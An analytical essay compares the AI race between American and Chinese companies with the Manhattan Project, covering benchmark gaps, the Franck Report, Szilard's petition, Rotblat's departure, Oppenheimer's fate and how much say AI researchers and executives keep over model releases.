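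AI companies know much more about one another than the bomb's builders knew about their rivals. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap has recently been at the lower end of that range or below it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), in a comparison dated 3 December 2026, measured how long models with published weights took to match the best private models' earlier scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind, so the leading Chinese developer was well ahead of an American one in publishing strong models.

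Other measures give different results. MeriTalk reported that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the best American model just 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 and described the gap as "effectively closed". That percentage doesn't show how many months of work separate the two. In October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an independent index. The gap was wider in hacking, which matters most to anyone worried about an attack. The best model with published weights, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched private models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

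Whichever figure is best, the rival is really competing. Nobody could have drawn up such a table for Germany in 1944, and there would have been nothing to list in the German entry.

### What the tests leave out

A company can measure a rival's model only after the rival releases it. In July 2026 an unnamed Anthropic executive put the company's lead over Chinese competitors at six to 12 months. Moonshot released Kimi K3 that same week. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded a site that ranks AI models, then said Chinese models might be only two or three months behind, when people used to say six to nine. *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026) ("'China's AI is only two or three months behind', and Silicon Valley can't sit still"), published by the Chinese news site 观察者网, relays both estimates from Bloomberg. Analysts thought Kimi K3 could narrow the American lead within weeks, according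 to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026).

Stoica's estimate was good, judging by the 93 days Raschka measured in December. The executive's estimate was out of date within days because Moonshot had finished a much better model that outsiders could not yet test.

The same lack of information can hide an American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the weaknesses in cryptography, so comparing public models probably understates what the two companies can do. Chinese companies may also be holding models back. Public tests don't reveal what a government has built for its own use either. A physicist reading German journals in 1942 had the same difficulty in judging what Germany had built.

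Intentions are even harder to measure. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes a single contest but also "divergent national strategies", and its paper is about how China's openly published models strengthen Chinese industry. A country can build excellent models for use in factories and have little interest in being first to superintelligence. American companies that race towards superintelligence because they think China is doing so could therefore be wrong about China's aims, even if they are right about its abilities.

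Ellsberg compared the fear of a German bomb with a later mistake, the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In *The Doomsday Machine* he recalled working seventy-hour weeks in his first summer at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute. He and his colleagues wanted to deter a surprise attack by the hundreds of long-range missiles they expected the Soviet Union to have. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. Some people who study the risks of AI see both episodes as a warning that brilliant and well-meaning experts can talk their government into racing a rival that isn't racing. They advise anyone who wants a crash programme to find out first whether the rival has one.

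The advice is sensible, but governments can also underestimate their rivals. Houghton writes that American experts agreed the Soviet Union would probably not have an atomic bomb before 1953, and they were wrong by almost four years. Officials who had learned from the German case to discount their rivals would have been even more surprised. The warning also assumes that a government must be persuaded before a sprint begins. Without waiting for an intelligence report, American companies are already putting a larger share of national output into AI than the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

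Better information may not slow AI companies down either. The discovery in 1944 that Germany was far behind did not stop the Manhattan Project, and American AI companies in 2026 know that their rival is close. General Groves could have halted work for three months that winter without losing any ground to Germany. If an American AI company paused for three months and Moonshot kept up its pace, the company's best public model would be roughly level with Moonshot's Kimi.

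## Do the people who build the technology keep a say over its use?

Martin and Halina list five differences between AI and the Manhattan Project, but they accept one strong similarity. Specialists may be good at creating a technology, they write, but their ideas about how to use it "often hold little sway" with the people who decide. The military used the bomb in ways that suited those in authority, and Martin and Halina expect the same to happen with whatever AI researchers produce.

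They cite only the Franck Report as evidence. But one project scientist resigned, and others tried to influence how the bomb was used. Seven wrote the report, 70 signed a petition and four gave the government official advice.

### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos early in 1944 with the British team. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that Hitler would not dare to use one. In March, Groves came to dinner where Rotblat was staying and remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls his shock at hearing this while thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. When it became clear towards the end of the year that the Germans had given up on a bomb, he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

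Rhodes told Patel in 2023 that Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in May 1945, when he heard that Germany had been defeated. This seems to be a mistake. Rotblat also said in an interview held by the National Security Archive that he left at the end of 1944, and an essayist who corresponded with him gives the same date in The New York Review of Books.

The date Rotblat left affects how we judge his colleagues. He left because of what he had learned about the German bomb, and others who had joined for the same reason could have left then too. Rhodes instead has him wait for a victory that everyone knew about, which came more than four months later. When Rotblat asked his colleagues why they stayed, most said they were curious to see whether the calculations would prove correct. They thought scientists should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test, which left them very little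 time, since the military bombed Hiroshima three weeks after Trinity. Some expected the bomb to save American lives, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat, writing forty years later, thought that even these people were a minority and that most scientists were content to let others decide.

Rotblat's departure had no effect as a protest. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick dossier on him, with allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the agents had invented conversations, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

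People who leave AI companies over safety can say so publicly. Jacob Coxon published his reasons for leaving Anthropic in September 2026, and David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called that company's culture "broken" when he quit soon afterwards. Unlike Rotblat, they could start a public argument, but they gave up whatever influence they had inside their companies.

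### What the Franck Report argued

On 2 June 1945 Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, briefed its staff on the findings of the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson. The briefing set off a flurry of activity, according to Atomic Archive, and nine days later a committee of seven led by the Nobel laureate James Franck had finished its report.

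Franck, Hughes and colleagues wrote *The Franck Report* (1945) because they knew of a danger of which "the rest of mankind is unaware". They did not claim any authority on national policy.

The Franck Report first considered how the United States might protect itself in a world with atomic bombs. It argued that secrecy would work for a few years at most, because scientists everywhere knew the basic facts of fission. The country couldn't control the world's uranium either, since the Soviet Union was so large that it must have some. Building more bombs than anyone else wouldn't bring safety, because an enemy who felt outgunned might be tempted to strike first. The remaining options were international control or scattering America's cities and industries across the countryside.

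The committee therefore argued against a surprise attack on Japan, whether or not international control was possible. If an international agreement was possible, a surprise attack might destroy the trust it needed, so the United States should first show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement was impossible, an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", so the country should put off even a demonstration to lengthen its lead. The committee could still accept an attack on Japan after a demonstration, and perhaps an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

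The committee's forecast of the timing has held up very well. It thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima. It was less accurate about the weapon, guessing that in ten years a bomb with perhaps 20 kilograms of active material might equal 20,000 tons of TNT. Los Alamos got roughly that yield from about six kilograms of plutonium at the Trinity test five weeks later. The committee probably made this error because it was based in Chicago and was not supposed to know what Los Alamos was doing. The case for delay was also weaker than the committee could have known, because Soviet spies were already inside the project.

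Franck took the report to Washington. One of Stimson's aides told him, untruthfully, that the secretary was away, so he left it with an assistant, according to the Nuclear Museum. Compton attached a note complaining that the report left out the lives the bomb might save. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next one would bring. Historians don't know whether Stimson ever read the report. A military censor read it and altered it in ink. The report had said that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", and the censor reworded the passage to remove the mention of tacticians.

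The report also came too late. The Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

### Four scientists who agreed with the government

The Interim Committee had its own scientific panel of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Oppenheimer. On 16 June the panel gave its opinion on the first use of the bomb in the two-page *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), which Oppenheimer signed for all four. The panel reported that their fellow scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, and others wanted whatever military use would best induce surrender. The panel leaned towards the second group and wrote, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

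The panel ended by saying that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in atomic energy and "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems it raised. This disclaimer is strange, because the panel had just given military and political advice. In practice it weakened only the dissenters' case, because the government had already decided to do what the panel recommended.

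The disclaimer was also too sweeping. How long the United States could keep its monopoly was a political question that depended on physics and engineering, and the Chicago scientists answered it much better than President Truman did. The Oppenheimer biographer Kai Bird describes Oppenheimer's meeting with Truman after the war in PBS's *Kai Bird on the Triumph and Tragedy of Robert Oppenheimer* (2023). Truman asked when the Russians would get the bomb. Oppenheimer thought it would take them a few years, but Truman said they never would.

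The panel had no such advantage in judging whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. In February 1960 Oppenheimer told an interviewer that he would have wanted a much more explicit warning if he had viewed the Japanese government in 1945 as he did later. He thought he would also have "tried to get a negotiated peace without the use of the bomb". The full transcript became public only recently. Daniel (2026), in *J. Robert Oppenheimer Oral Histories Still Spark Discussion to This Day*, reports that the passage surprised Bird, who wondered what documents Oppenheimer had seen by 1960. If the remark fairly reflects what Oppenheimer thought in 1945, the panel ruled out the alternatives without knowing enough about Japan, and the officials it was advising knew more.

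Oppenheimer had his own reasons for wanting the bomb used, which Bird explained in WNYC Studios' *Adapting Oppenheimer’s Life Story to Film, with Biographer Kai Bird*. Oppenheimer believed that nobody would understand the weapon until they had seen it used in combat, and that otherwise two countries armed with atomic bombs would fight the next war. That spring, when physicists at Los Alamos met to ask why they were still working so hard after Germany's defeat, he answered with a question Niels Bohr had once asked him, whether the bomb was big enough to end all war.

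Oppenheimer knew what the bomb would do. His secretary, Anne Wilson, remembered him muttering about "those poor little people" on the way to work after Trinity. Bird's co-author, Martin Sherwin, worked out that in the same week Oppenheimer was telling the bomber crews what height to detonate the bomb at for the greatest destruction.

So the panel is a poor example of experts whom the government ignored, because officials agreed with it about the bombing. They did ignore most of its other advice, which was to tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it and ask how they might all cooperate. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but he did not call it atomic or ask for suggestions.

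### A petition that never reached the president

Leo Szilard, who helped write the Franck Report, also tried to reach Truman directly. In the spring of 1945 he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to pass it on. Early in July he wrote a petition asking the president not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war, and fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it. In a covering letter to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, he pointed out that many people condemned ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and argued that scientists who kept quiet about the bomb would have less excuse (Szilard 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*).

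Szilard then softened the petition to attract more signatures. The final version, dated the day after Trinity, had 70, including his own. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) now asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, Szilard wrote, the president should weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed this version.

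At Oak Ridge the petition spread quickly until military authorities stopped it. They said it was a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Edward Teller meant to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had "no business to meddle" in that kind of politics. Oppenheimer himself had recommended using the bomb a few weeks earlier. Teller later said he was ashamed of having listened to him.

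Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who gave it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who gave it to Groves. The petition did not reach Stimson's office until August, and an assistant there filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Compartmentalisation had also limited how many people knew enough to sign it.

The final version probably would not have made much difference even if Truman had read it. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan's prime minister publicly dismissed them two days later. The terms did not mention the atomic bomb or say what would happen to the emperor, and Szilard might well have found them too vague. But Truman could have read the petition and believed he had done what its signers asked, because the changes Szilard made so that it was easier to sign also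 made it easier to satisfy. He could not have believed he had done what the earlier July draft asked, which 59 people had signed.

After the war Groves looked for evidence that would let him punish Szilard, and even asked Churchill's scientific adviser whether Szilard had given away secrets, but he found nothing. The less famous signers had more to fear. Two lists in the project's files sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left. Gene Dannen, who published the lists' contents alongside the petition, concludes that officials probably used them for retaliation. Few signers kept working in the weapons industry, though some left by choice.

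### Conant's warning and Bird's advice

Oppenheimer soon changed his view of the role of scientists. On 17 August 1945, eleven days after Hiroshima, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues' *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (1945) gave Stimson the same four men's opinions on the future of national security. Jennet Conant writes in Alta that Oppenheimer regretted his earlier stand within a month of the bombings and began pressing the Truman administration for international control. When he told the president he felt he had blood on his hands, Truman replied that the blood was on his own hands, and later called him a "cry-baby scientist".

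In 1946 Oppenheimer played the main part in drafting the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a proposal to put atomic energy under the United Nations. The Soviet Union rejected the version American diplomats presented, as Thorpe thinks the diplomats probably intended. After the Soviet test in 1949, Oppenheimer and other government advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which they called a "weapon of genocide". Truman approved the programme anyway. In 1954 a security panel found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one to take away his clearance, citing his left-wing associations from the 1930s. Bird told WNYC Studios that Groves had read about those associations in Oppenheimer's FBI file but still hired him when the Army needed a bomb.

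Conant tells Altman and other technology leaders to note "the terrible swiftness of Oppenheimer's fall from grace". She writes that the government quickly dispensed with his advice "once it had taken possession of his invention". She mistakenly connects Altman's remark to GPT-4, but her warning doesn't depend on that connection.

Conant's warning depends on how quickly the government discarded Oppenheimer, and that is less clear than she suggests. He kept his access to officials for several years. They asked for his advice, let him draft proposals, and overruled him when he opposed something they wanted. An AI executive who took Conant's warning to mean that officials would stop asking for advice might be reassured by frequent meetings with them, just as Oppenheimer could have been in 1948.

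Bird draws almost the opposite lesson from Oppenheimer's life. His New York Times essay appeared in July 2023, days before the film opened, and the Oman Observer reprinted it as *The tragedy of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023). Bird believes the 1954 hearing was a warning to scientists to stay out of politics, and that the country has been worse at debating science ever since. On AI, he writes that politicians "need to listen more to technology innovators like Sam Altman", and to the physicists Kip Thorne and Michio Kaku. He repeated the argument that month in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Destroyer of Worlds* (2023), where he complained that Americans leave such questions to elected politicians who often have no expertise.

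Bird wants regulation as well. He told PBS that Oppenheimer would be calling for it if he were alive. The Week's *Biographer who inspired 'Oppenheimer' backs bill banning use of AI* reports that Bird backed a Senate bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons.

Conant and Bird agree that the government treated Oppenheimer badly. Conant warns inventors not to count on being heard, while Bird asks politicians to listen to them. Both could be right, but Bird's list of people to listen to includes Altman, who has a conflict of interest. Unlike Thorne and Kaku, he would be advising politicians on the rules for his own AI company.

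Bird also blames too much on the hearing. He writes that politicians chose to silence Oppenheimer and that this led to a costly arms race. But the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested thermonuclear weapons by August 1953, eight months before the hearing began. The hearing also didn't silence every scientist. Rotblat helped found the Pugwash Conferences in 1957, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to limit nuclear weapons.

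Many nuclear experts did advise the government for decades, but this created other problems. In *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) discusses a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson about scientists who advised the government and argued for arms control in public while working for weapons-makers in private. While reading it, Matias made a bingo card of themes that recur in debates about AI, including technologists who insist that developing dangerous systems further is the only way to protect society, and scientists who keep their investments and consulting work secret. If Wilson is right, politicians who follow Bird's advice also need to ask who is paying the experts they consult.

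### Is an AI chief executive in Oppenheimer's position?

Christopher Nolan, who directed *Oppenheimer*, says AI scientists have told him they are having an "Oppenheimer moment". Gardels reports this in *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI* and notes that some people already compare Altman to Oppenheimer.

The comparison suits a worried scientist better than it suits Altman. Groves picked Oppenheimer to run one laboratory and could have replaced him. Oppenheimer owned no part of the bomb and had no authority over it once it left Los Alamos. Altman, by contrast, runs a company that decides when to release what it makes. Alta quotes him telling the journalist Kara Swisher in March 2023 that OpenAI's approach required "continual deployment in the world".

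Groves is a closer match for an AI chief executive. He found the sites, placed the contracts, hired the head of the laboratory and decided who could know what. When Altman spoke in 2019 of matching the scale of the Manhattan Project, he was describing Groves's job. But Groves needed the president's consent to use the bomb, so a chief executive who approves a release also does some of Truman's job.

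Torenberg begins his essay on AI with a scene from Nolan's film in which Truman tells Oppenheimer that people in Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. The line makes sense because the builder and the user were different people. A company that trains a model and sells it is both builder and user, at least until a customer uses the model in a way the company didn't intend.

For chief executives, this nearly reverses Martin and Halina's lesson. The Chicago scientists urged officials to wait, to warn people, or to demonstrate the weapon before using it. An AI executive can do all three with an unreleased model. Executives also know more about their models than officials do, whereas the 1945 panel relied on the government for information about Japan. An executive who says that such decisions belong to politicians may be sincere, but already has the power to make them, unlike Oppenheimer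 when he gave up any claim to that power.

Competition limits what an executive can achieve by withholding a model. According to RealClearBooks' *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's history of AI describes competition sweeping aside the people and personal commitments that stood for safety. A company that holds back its model cannot stop another from releasing one just as dangerous. That is a good reason to want regulation or an agreement among companies, but executives still have a choice that Oppenheimer lacked. They can withhold a model if they accept losing customers, while he had no way to keep the bomb from the Army.

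Governments can also take some of the power away, as Washington did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. Conant's warning will fit better as officials take more control over AI. Klare (2025), in *Trump’s AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment*, already gives Oppenheimer's role to the president instead of an executive. The comparison is awkward because Oppenheimer never set national policy, but Klare puts the responsibility on someone who can set it.

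Researchers inside the companies are in much the same position as the scientists in Chicago. They can write reports, sign letters or leave, but others decide how the technology is used. They have more bargaining power than those scientists did, because rival companies want to hire them and they can speak in public. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to go to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Scientists at Los Alamos never tried anything similar. But OpenAI's employees used their power to bring back their chief executive, which doesn't show that they could make him stop a release.

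*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, a Common Dreams opinion piece of 4 December 2026, draws a different lesson from the bomb, which is that scientists have "considerable influence and agency" and therefore a heavy responsibility. This can be reconciled with Martin and Halina's view, because the physicists' influence declined over time. In 1939 Szilard could help bring the idea of a bomb to the president's attention. By 1945 the government had factories, a weapon almost ready and officials who expected to use it, and Szilard couldn't get a petition to the president.
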